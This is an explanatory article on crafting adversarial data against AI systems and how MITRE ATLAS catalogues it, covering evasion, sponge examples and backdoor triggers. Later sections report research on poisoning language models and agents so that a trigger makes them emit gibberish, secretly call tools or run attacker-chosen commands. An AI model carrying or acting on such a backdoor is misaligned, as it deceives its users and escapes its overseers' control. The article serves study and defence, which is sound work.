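# Crafting Adversarial Data: An Attack Technique Against AI Systems and Its Place in the ATLAS Framework

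## Background on models, attackers and attack frameworks

Adversarial data are inputs designed to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model give the output an attacker wants. The input might be a photograph that a model mislabels, or a malicious file that a malware detector lets through. The attacker changes the input and not the model, often by so little that a person would not notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of two pictures of a panda that look identical to the human eye, although a network labels only one of them correctly. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the production of such inputs as Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) in *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

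### How a classifier turns an image into a label

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose an online marketplace bans the sale of tortoises. Whenever a seller uploads a photograph, the marketplace sends it to a web service, where an image classifier returns the name of the animal. Listings labelled "tortoise" go to a human reviewer, and the rest go live. This arrangement is common. Cloud providers rent out models that customers can query without knowing anything about how the provider trained them.

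For the classifier, a photograph is a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write the classifier as a function $f$ that maps such a list, $x$, to one of $k$ labels. Scores come in between. A neural network multiplies and adds the pixel values through many layers, using internal numbers called parameters, and ends with one raw score $z_i$ for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

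$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

One can then read $p_i$ as the probability the network assigns to label $i$. For a photograph of a tortoise, the network might output 0.90 for tortoise, 0.07 for frog and 0.03 for cat, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. Some services return all the scores, while others return only the label, which gives an attacker less information.

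A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is, given the right answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the correct class is "tortoise", the loss is about 0.11 when the network gives it a probability of 0.90 and about 2.66 when the probability is only 0.07. To train the network, developers run it on many labelled photographs and gradually adjust its parameters until the average loss is low.

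Developers choose the direction of each adjustment using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises when each parameter increases slightly. They then adjust the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small step in the direction of this gradient, spread across all the pixels, lowers the score of the correct label faster than any other step of the same length.

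*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes a two-class detector that computes a single score $g(x)$ and calls the input legitimate if the score is below zero and malicious otherwise. In a linear detector, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight for each input feature and $b$ is a constant. The gradient is $w$ for every input, so an attacker who knows the weights knows which features to change first. In a neural network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so the attacker has to recompute it after each step.

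The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. These are the points where $g(x) = 0$ or, with more than two classes, where the two highest scores tie. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, which leaves many directions in which to search for the boundary.

Szegedy and colleagues measured how much the direction of a change to an input matters. They altered images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to fool a small network trained to classify them. With an average distortion of 0.058, the network misclassified every digit in the training set. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 5 percent of the digits. This network's decision boundary therefore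 ran close to every digit, but in directions that random noise almost never follows. This is why adversarial data must be crafted, and why a model can pass ordinary tests with noisy images and still be easy to fool.

### Training and deployment

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the life of a predictive model into a training stage, in which an algorithm sets the parameters, and a deployment stage, in which the finished model labels new inputs. Attacks during training are called poisoning. Somebody might add mislabelled pictures of tortoises to the web service's training data, and the resulting model would then make mistakes on other people's photographs too. In an evasion attack, the seller alters one photograph after the model is finished, and the model labels every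 other photograph as before.

Checking every training picture for tampering does not protect a model against evasion, which works even when the training data are clean.

Backdoor attacks involve both training and deployment. The attacker first plants a response to some pattern during training, and later puts that pattern into an input to trigger the response. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and deployment inputs. The distinction between training and deployment attacks also blurs when a company retrains its model on user inputs, because those inputs then become training data.

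### Describing an attacker

Whether someone could attack a classifier is too vague a question to answer on its own, so researchers specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

The usual goals of an attack come from general computer security. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong answers that suit the attacker, such as classifying a tortoise as a frog, while it works normally for everyone else. An attack on availability stops legitimate users from using the system. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model itself. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, arranges attacks in a grid by goal and stage, and leaves the cell for availability attacks through deployment inputs empty. Vassilev and colleagues can fill that cell because researchers have since built inputs that attack availability by increasing a model's energy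 use or response time. Most research on changed inputs, though, is about wrong labels.

Vassilev and colleagues call an attack untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. A seller who only wants the listing to go live is making an untargeted attack, since any label except "tortoise" will work. The attack is targeted if the seller needs the label "cat" so that the photograph matches a listing for cats. Biggio and Roli prefer "error-generic" and "error-specific", because the meaning of "targeted" varies between papers, and older work had already used it for attacks on a particular user or a particular set of inputs.

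Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters (Vassilev and colleagues also include the training data) and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and see outputs, but knows little else. Gray-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. As Biggio and Roli point out, anyone who uses an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its developers trained it on pictures of animals.

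Much research assumes white-box access, which hardly any outsider has to a commercial service, because it gives a worst case. Weaker tests can mislead badly. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 study in which Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had worked on only 0.025 percent of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear detector. Šrndić and Laskov credited the detector's nonlinearity, but their strategy was suited to linear models. When they later used an attack designed for nonlinear models, nonlinear detectors proved vulnerable too. However, a white-box success shows only that a damaging input exists, not whether someone without that access would find it.

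Withholding a model's parameters may protect it less than its owner hopes. Biggio and colleagues tested detectors of malicious PDF files against simulated attackers who could add elements to a file but not remove any. An attacker with perfect knowledge of a linear detector almost always needed only five to ten additions to evade it. Another attacker lacked the parameters and had only 100 sample files with the detector's classification of each. This attacker trained a proxy model on those samples and crafted files to evade the proxy. In the basic form of the attack, these files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than those crafted with perfect knowledge. However, the second attacker still knew the detector's features and model type, which is much more than most outsiders know.

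Capability describes what the attacker can control or access. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs at deployment, as well as the ability to query the model. Their sixth item, the "label limit", is a restriction: the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. The seller in the marketplace has complete control of the photograph but can query the classifier only by uploading listings and seeing which ones go live. An attacker with an account on the web service itself would get a label for every query, and perhaps the scores.

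Capability also has limits that come from the attacker's own purposes. An altered malicious program must still run, and an altered spam email must still sell something. Biggio and Roli combine all this in one expression, which for a single input $x$ reads

$$\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} \mathcal{A}(x', \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well the altered input $x'$ serves the attacker's goal, $\theta$ is what the attacker knows, and $\Phi(x)$ is the set of alterations the attacker can make to $x$. Two studies may report very different success rates only because they make different assumptions about $\theta$ and $\Phi$.

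### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on adversarial data began with spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows everything about it. On a collection with 481 spam emails, a standard filter missed 94, but it missed all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each email. A filter designed with that spammer in mind missed 93. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers rarely have perfect knowledge, and showed how a spammer could learn enough to evade a linear filter by sending it test messages. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find inputs that a model would misclassify. Biggio and colleagues wanted to know whether nonlinear malware detectors could withstand an attack designed for them. Szegedy and colleagues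 were trying to understand what image networks learn. They expected that changing a label would take visible changes to the picture, but found hardly perceptible changes that made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a variety of photographs "ostrich". They named such inputs "adversarial examples", and reported that many of them also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Linear classifiers have the same problem, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out, though readers often took it for a flaw of deep networks in particular. Biggio and Roli complain that later papers date the whole field from 2014 and keep rediscovering what earlier work had established.

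### What an attack framework is for

A threat model of this kind describes one attacker and one system, but a security team deals with many of both and needs to compare its incidents with other people's. An attack framework collects the methods attackers use and gives them shared names. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, which covers attacks on ordinary computer networks. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe in *MITRE ATT&CK* how it grew out of exercises on a live part of MITRE's corporate network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed the same list of intruder behaviour. MITRE published the list in 2015 with 96 techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of the part on business networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

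MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, meaning the attacker's aim at that point, and a technique as the "how". A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, and a procedure is the exact way a real attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique. For example, an intruder who wants passwords is pursuing the tactic Credential Access. Copying stored credentials out of the operating system is a technique for it, and copying them from one particular protected store in Windows is a sub-technique. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include all of them.

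Companies use the framework to plan test attacks and look for gaps in their defences. Strom and colleagues warn against treating it as a checklist. Some entries describe routine administrative tasks, such as displaying a computer's network settings, and an alert for each one would overwhelm analysts. Readers can therefore infer little from a technique's inclusion in such a framework about how often attackers use it or how much harm it does.

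ATLAS applies the same structure to AI systems. Its July 2026 release has sixteen tactics, and MITRE links fourteen of them, including Reconnaissance, Initial Access and Exfiltration, to counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Access can be as indirect as using a product that contains a model, which is the only access the marketplace seller has. AI Attack Staging covers the preparation of an attack on a particular model, and includes training proxy models, poisoning the target and crafting adversarial data. ATLAS therefore groups poisoning and crafting under one tactic, whereas NIST separates them by the stage at which they occur. MITRE adds that attackers can do some of this work offline, which makes it difficult to mitigate. The marketplace, for example, cannot see what a seller does to a photograph before uploading it.

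## Which inputs count as adversarial data

In ATLAS, adversarial data are inputs that an attacker has modified to have a desired effect on the target model. MITRE's examples include wrong labels, missed detections and maximum energy use. The attacker usually keeps the change small or confined enough to escape notice, as with the altered tortoise photograph, but MITRE adds that "human perceptibility may not always be a concern".

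Under this definition, whether a file is adversarial depends on the target model and the attacker's goal. A photograph that the seller's proxy model misclassifies but the marketplace's classifier labels correctly is a failed attempt, and one that works today may stop working when the provider retrains the classifier. If the classifier labels a seller's photograph of a cat "frog", the error does not help a seller who wants to hide tortoises, so the photograph is not adversarial.

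### The formal definition

Researchers who compare attacks need a test that a computer can apply. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the original input, $y$ its true label and $x'$ the changed input. Following Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y$$

Here $d$ is a distance between inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. For a targeted attack, the second condition becomes $f(x') = t$, where $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. Researchers who use this budget assume that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows, so they can keep the label $y$ for thousands of altered images without having anyone check them. Many papers also require the model to label the original correctly, while some count $x'$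 as adversarial whenever the model labels it differently from $x$.

The usual distances are $\ell_p$ norms of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$, which is the changed input minus the original. The $\ell_0$ distance is the number of nonzero entries in $\delta$. The $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single entry, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

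If an attacker changes the brightness values of a three-pixel image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the perturbation is (0, 0.3, −0.4). Its $\ell_0$ distance is 2, its $\ell_2$ distance is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, and its $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.4. If the attacker instead brightens every pixel by 0.1, the $\ell_0$ distance rises to 3, while the $\ell_2$ distance falls to about 0.17 and the $\ell_\infty$ distance to 0.1.

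The choice of distance matters more in larger images. In a 784-pixel image of a digit, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ distance of only 0.1 but an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both measures. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 permits the faint change everywhere and forbids the white dot, while an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 does the opposite. A claim that a model is "robust" means little without a stated distance and budget. Carlini and colleagues add that the right choice depends on the task. For instance, if each feature is either present or absent, counting changes makes more sense than measuring their size.

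Each definition covers inputs that the other excludes. ATLAS sets no perturbation budget and includes effects that are not errors. The formal definition does not require an attacker, so $x'$ counts whether somebody designed it or a dirty lens produced it, and whether or not anyone gains from the mistake. A harmless program that a detector flags as malicious could qualify, although a malware author has no use for it.

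### Hard cases

Suppose the seller keeps uploading ordinary, unaltered photographs of tortoises until the classifier gets one wrong. That photograph falls outside the ATLAS definition because nobody modified it. Under the formal definition, its distance from the original is zero, which is within any budget, so it counts unless the researcher also requires a correct label for the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this the "test set attack" and point out that it threatens every model with a nonzero error rate. They collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Some users had staged elaborate pictures, but a granola bar and a traffic cone also worked. Gilmer and colleagues prefer to define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input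 that an attacker intentionally designed to cause a mistake. They care that an adversary supplied the input. That seems right for the marketplace, where the forbidden listing goes live whether or not the seller altered the photograph.

An attacker might also build an image from scratch that looks like static to a person but that the classifier labels "cat" with high confidence. The formal definition doesn't cover this case, because static has no true label $y$ and there is no original $x$ from which to measure a distance. ATLAS's wording may not fit either, since it is debatable whether someone has "modified" an input they made from scratch. But the attacker still gets the intended effect, and I would be surprised if MITRE meant to exclude it.

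 Sounds offer a real parallel: Gilmer and colleagues cite research on voice commands that human listeners cannot understand but that devices obey.

A wig worn to pass an automated identity check is a large, visible, physical change. It fits ATLAS, which has a sub-technique called Manual Modification for changes that attackers make by hand. It does not fit the formal definition, because the camera never recorded the undisguised face, so again there is no original. If researchers supplied one and set a budget large enough to allow the wig, the same budget would probably allow a photograph of somebody else, and they could no longer assume that the true label stays the same.

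A poisoned training sample is not adversarial data under either the formal definition or MITRE's description. The formal definition keeps the model $f$ fixed while the input changes, whereas a poisoned sample is meant to change $f$. MITRE lists poisoning separately, and its description of crafting concerns attackers who work against a model that already exists, although the phrase "inputs to an AI model" could be read broadly enough to include training data.

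### Inputs that waste energy

A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea in *Sponge Examples* (2020) after observing that two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation.

In language models, much of the difference comes from tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. A familiar word may be a single token, while the model breaks an unfamiliar one into several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a rare 16-letter word that takes four tokens, or seven with one typing error. In the worst case, 16 characters become 16 tokens. A translation model also runs once for each token it produces, so an input that leads to a long output takes even more computation. Many networks also turn negative internal values into zeros, and some specialised chips save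 energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that leaves fewer zeros makes such a chip use more energy.

Shumailov and colleagues mainly used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding, to find inputs that take a lot of computing resources to process. The algorithm starts with a pool of random sentences or images, measures the resources each one uses, keeps the most demanding tenth, and combines and randomly alters those to form the next pool. An attacker with white-box access can estimate resource use from the number of operations, while one with black-box access can time the responses instead. The researchers also considered a "blind" attacker, who cannot query the target and has to reuse inputs found on another model.

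Results varied greatly by task. On one English–German translation model, sponge inputs required about 28 times as much graphics processor energy as ordinary text of the same length. Random strings required only 1.55 times as much, so the search accounted for most of the increase. When the task was to judge whether sentences were grammatical, even the longest sponge inputs only doubled the energy. Blind attacks were much weaker. Inputs developed on one translation model required about 41 times the normal energy on that model, but only 1.75 to 2.8 times on three others. For image classifiers, the increase was 1 to 3 percent in a simulation of a specialised chip, too small to measure reliably on graphics processors. Attackers have little to exploit there because the classifiers resize every image to the same dimensions and perform much the same calculation on each.

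Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's commercial Azure translator without knowing anything about its design. They used inputs of only 50 characters to raise the response time from an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text to as much as 6 seconds. The widely quoted factor of 6,000 therefore compares the slowest response with an average one. Results varied a lot within each pool of inputs, possibly because Azure stored earlier translations and returned them almost instantly. Still, all four runs found very slow inputs, and some 50-character requests produced translations thousands of characters long. The experiments took about 200,000 queries. The researchers notified Microsoft, and together they had sponge examples added to MITRE's framework, which helps explain why an entry mostly about wrong answers also mentions energy.

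A sponge example therefore counts as adversarial data in ATLAS. It need not be an adversarial example in the formal sense, because the condition $f(x') \ne y$ does not depend on resource use. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) separates the two more strictly, describing sponge examples as inputs that maximise resource use while preserving the predicted class. The original search, however, scored candidates only by time or energy, so their outputs could be right or wrong. Other researchers have since targeted object detectors and networks that vary their amount of computation with the input, according to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025).

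An attacker can also make a model waste energy without crafting an input. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes tampering with training so that the finished model uses more energy on every input. This is poisoning rather than adversarial data because the inputs are ordinary.

Limits on the number of queries do not stop sponge examples, since each query does more damage. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs need, using that to set a threshold, and cutting off any input that exceeds it. This protects a phone's battery but helps less in a self-driving car, where a missing answer can be as dangerous as a late one, so the designers would have to plan for the worst case.

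### Whether attackers need small changes

Most research on adversarial examples uses the formal definition with a small budget. Gilmer and colleagues argue that few real attackers fit this definition. They found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random image, may add a perturbation within the budget, and wins if the model misclassifies the result. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues instead asked what limits real attackers face, and looked for an example of each limit.

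| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Any input that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that security guards do not notice |
| Any input with the required content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
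| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The boxing stream shows why invisibility matters little. The pirate wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, and the viewers, who are on the pirate's side, will put up with cropping or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. An attacker may well prefer a subtler change, because it might work for longer or be easier to deny. But if that fails, the attacker can make a bigger change or start with a different input.

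Gilmer and colleagues are just as sceptical about the most popular example in the literature, a stop sign altered slightly to confuse self-driving cars. Someone who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway.

They also argue that $\ell_p$ distances poorly measure what people notice. If a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone will see the difference, but for most images the distance is large because nearly every pixel's value changes. Two altered images can also be equally far from the original in $\ell_2$ distance even though one looks almost unchanged and the other badly damaged.

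Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a well-known classifier of handwritten digits. Its designers had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in $\ell_\infty$ distance, and nobody had yet broken it within that limit despite many attempts. The researchers ignored the limit and altered only the background, which left the digits easy to read but reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle. This attack requires no knowledge of the model and took a median of six queries to find an error.

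One co-author, Ian Goodfellow, partly disagreed, and the paper includes his view. In his opinion, the total number of inputs a model gets wrong usually matters less for security than whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A random mistake on a test image may have none of these properties. He suggested weighing a defence by how often one expects an attacker to be present. In one comparison, a defended model made more mistakes than an undefended one on ordinary images but fewer under attack. The defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

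Carlini and colleagues, a group that also includes Goodfellow, later defended the fixed budget. They concede that it is "highly limited" and does not match real threats perfectly. Its advantage is that it turns robustness into a defined quantity, for example

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

One measure takes the greatest loss $L$ that a permitted change can produce for each image and averages it over all images. Another averages the size of the smallest change that causes an error. No comparable formula exists for "any change that preserves the content", because nobody can specify exactly which changes do.

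Worst cases are also worth measuring because ordinary tests miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have slightly less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. Researchers usually cannot compute the maximum in the formula exactly, so they run the best attacks they have and report the greatest damage, which may understate the true maximum if the attacks are weak.

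Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This is convincing when the attacker controls every pixel, as the marketplace seller does, because someone who can make any change that preserves the content can also make a tiny one. It is less convincing when the attacker has to hold an object up to a camera or keep a program working, because the tiny change that fools the model may not be available. Withstanding small perturbations within a budget is much weaker evidence of how a model will fare against realistic attackers, since the digit classifier passed that test and a line across the image still defeated it.

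### Backdoor triggers

Backdoor triggers are the worst fit among the inputs ATLAS includes under crafting. MITRE's general description lists white-box optimization, black-box optimization, black-box transfer and manual modification as methods the attacker may use, depending on their knowledge of the target and access to it. It does not mention a fifth sub-technique, Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004), which covers the later step of a backdoor attack, when the attacker puts the trigger pattern into an input. With the other four, the attacker looks for a weakness in the model, and nobody needs to have tampered with it beforehand.

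*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how this could happen when a company pays somebody else to train its model. The company specifies the network's architecture and checks the finished model on test images that the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the wrong label, and includes them in the training data. The network learns to classify normal images correctly and to give the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. The company's test images do not contain the trigger, so the model passes.

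In one experiment, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit as the trigger, and tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. On normal images, the tampered networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an untampered network's. On images with the bright pixel, the tampered networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.91 percent of the time. Some first-layer filters, which detect simple visual patterns, had specialised in recognising the trigger.

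The researchers then tampered with a detector of American traffic signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger. Depending on the picture, the detector classified 90 to 94 percent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. In another version of the attack, the yellow square was meant to cause any wrong label. It reduced the tampered detector's accuracy to 1.3 percent. An untampered detector classified 82 percent of the marked signs correctly, down from 90 percent without the square.

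Taken literally, both definitions cover these inputs. Someone has modified the digit to get a desired effect, and the $\ell_0$ distance is 1, the smallest possible. But the attacker could have chosen almost any pattern and did not have to search for a weak point near the original image. Gu and colleagues describe ordinary adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody has sabotaged. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers fixed those bugs, because a network is supposed to recognise particular features and respond to them. A company worried about backdoors therefore has to ask where its model and training data came from, since the input itself may contain nothing more unusual than a sticky note.

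### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Attackers who do not train the model have to insert poisoned samples into somebody else's data. Experiments on small image classifiers often poison a large share of the training set. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with poisoning rates of up to 20 percent. The triggers worked at least 96.7 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points. Mislabeling training images without adding a trigger visibly reduced ordinary performance, which a developer would be more likely to notice.

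One percent of a large language model's training data would be an enormous amount of text, but attackers may need far less, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text.

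The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports similar results for backdoors that make an AI agent secretly use one of its software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49 percent of the data. Backdoors commonly took hold from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples therefore seems to matter more than their share of the data, but no single threshold applies to every attack. The threshold was at least three times higher for hidden tool use than for gibberish, though the models and training methods also differed.

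Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of the further training stages that developers put a language model through before release. In one of their experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the initial training data to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the command, which gives a much higher success rate than a single attempt would.

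| Model size (parameters) | Success with an ordinary-text trigger | Success with a rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable to both triggers, but all three are small by current standards, and it is uncertain whether the trend continues in commercial models. Success with the rare string also depended heavily on the amount of poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 percent of the data, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. That figure is weak evidence of the exact rate because it comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced a rate of only 0.8 percent.

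Ordinary-text triggers also pose a problem for the definitions. An attacker has to place a rare string where the agent will read it, which matches MITRE's description of inserting a trigger. But an ordinary-text trigger can already be part of a legitimate user's request. In that case the attacker modifies nothing after training, so the input that sets off the backdoor is not adversarial data.

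## The place of crafting in the ATLAS framework

In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, MITRE assigns Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) to the tactic AI Attack Staging and lists five sub-techniques under it. MITRE labels the technique as relevant to predictive AI and rates it Realized, the highest of three grades of evidence. MITRE also names techniques that an attacker may use before or after crafting. To do harm with a crafted photograph, for example, an attacker has to know enough about the target model to make the photograph and then has to get it to the model.

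### Preparation out of the defender's sight

Besides crafting, poisoning and training proxy models, AI Attack Staging includes generating deepfakes and checking that an attack works. The most similar tactic in ATT&CK is Resource Development, which ATLAS also has and which covers obtaining tools, accounts and computers. Turning a research paper into a working attack program is Resource Development, while running the program to alter a photograph of a tortoise is AI Attack Staging. But MITRE also counts "custom made attacks for the victim model" as Resource Development, so an analyst could reasonably classify the same work under either tactic.

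Initial Access, which ATLAS shares with ATT&CK, covers gaining a foothold in a system. AI Model Access, which like AI Attack Staging has no counterpart in ATT&CK, covers people who can use a model without breaking into anything, such as a marketplace seller who uploads a photograph or a customer who pays for an account with the web service that runs the classifier.

Defenders detect intrusions mainly from traces on their own systems, such as logins, network traffic and requests to a model, and an attacker who computes a perturbation on a home computer leaves none. How much defenders can see therefore depends on what the attacker needed from the target beforehand. An attacker who steals a model may show up in the owner's logs, but can then craft and test thousands of images without accessing the owner's systems again. An attacker who trains a proxy model on public photographs may not contact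 the target until the attack itself.

Training a proxy on the target's own answers is more visible to the defender. The provider has a log of every query, although each may be an ordinary photograph and the account may look like any busy customer's. The crafting starts later, on the attacker's own machine. Black-box optimization is the most visible, because the attacker keeps sending trial inputs to the target itself. MITRE warns red teams that the victim may be monitoring the interface.

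Two companies each hold part of the evidence. If the seller tests photographs through an account with the web service, only the service has a record of those tests. The marketplace receives a single upload, which the classifier passes.

### From access to effect

MITRE lists four techniques for gaining access to a model. AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) is black-box access through the interface the provider offers customers. With AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047), the attacker reaches the model only through a product built on it, although logs or metadata may reveal more than the designers intended. With Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041), the attacker can influence what a camera or other sensor records. Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) is white-box access, including the list of classes.

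An attacker needs access both to craft the input and to deliver it. The best access for one purpose may be useless for the other, so these four kinds of access should not be ranked on a single scale. Someone with a stolen copy of the marketplace's classifier can examine the whole model, but still has to upload a listing like any other seller to deliver the input.

Suppose the seller has no such copy. The seller already has access through a product (AML.T0047) by uploading listings, and gains access to the inference API (AML.T0040) with an account on the web service. The seller obtains a proxy model (AML.T0005), crafts a photograph against it (AML.T0043), and submits the photograph to the web service to check it on the real classifier (AML.T0042). Finally, the seller uploads the photograph to the marketplace. If the classifier returns "frog" and the listing goes live, the seller has carried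 out Evade AI Model (AML.T0015).

The check, which MITRE calls Verify Attack, lets the attacker choose when to attack. Without it, the seller could find out whether the photograph works only by posting a banned listing under a real account. MITRE notes that the check may be hard for a defender to notice, because the attacker may need very few queries, or none if they have an offline copy of the model. If a manufacturer installs the same model in thousands of cameras, an attacker can also test an input on one copy and use it against the others. The same applies to a cloud classifier that several marketplaces rent, since they share its weaknesses.

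An attack can still fail after a successful check. The provider may retrain the classifier in the meantime, or an image that works as a file may fail once the attacker prints it and a camera photographs the print.

Someone with a different aim could follow the same steps and end with Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031). A competitor might upload crafted photographs week after week until the marketplace lost confidence in its classifier and paid people to check every listing. MITRE describes the damage as time and money that the victim wastes on repairing the system and doing its work by hand. A single misclassified tortoise would be unlikely to cause that damage. The crafted files could be identical in both attacks, so an investigator could not tell from one file which attack it belonged to.

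MITRE names only two outcomes in the crafting record, evading a model and eroding confidence in it, even though the same record lists maximum energy use among the effects of adversarial data. Sponge examples, which are crafted to have that effect, appear under Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001), a sub-technique of Cost Harvesting, in which the attacker tries to run up the victim's bills. In the record for copying a model through queries, MITRE mentions that attackers can also use crafted data to flood a system with inputs that set off so many detections that analysts waste their time on them. Anyone who uses ATLAS to work out what crafted inputs could do to a system should search the whole catalogue rather than rely on the links from AML.T0043.

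### Skipped steps and repeated ones

The seller could have skipped some of these steps. MITRE notes that the files organisations publish sometimes include parts of the model they actually use, and an attacker who finds those parts can craft adversarial data against them without a proxy. A seller who edits photographs by hand needs neither a proxy nor an algorithm. A seller with no account at the web service might upload the photograph without the check, at the risk of a ban.

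Other attackers return to crafting if the check fails. They may also use the target's answers to improve the proxy before crafting again, a loop that MITRE mentions in its record for transfer attacks. With manual modification, crafting and checking can alternate so quickly that it makes little sense to call them separate stages.

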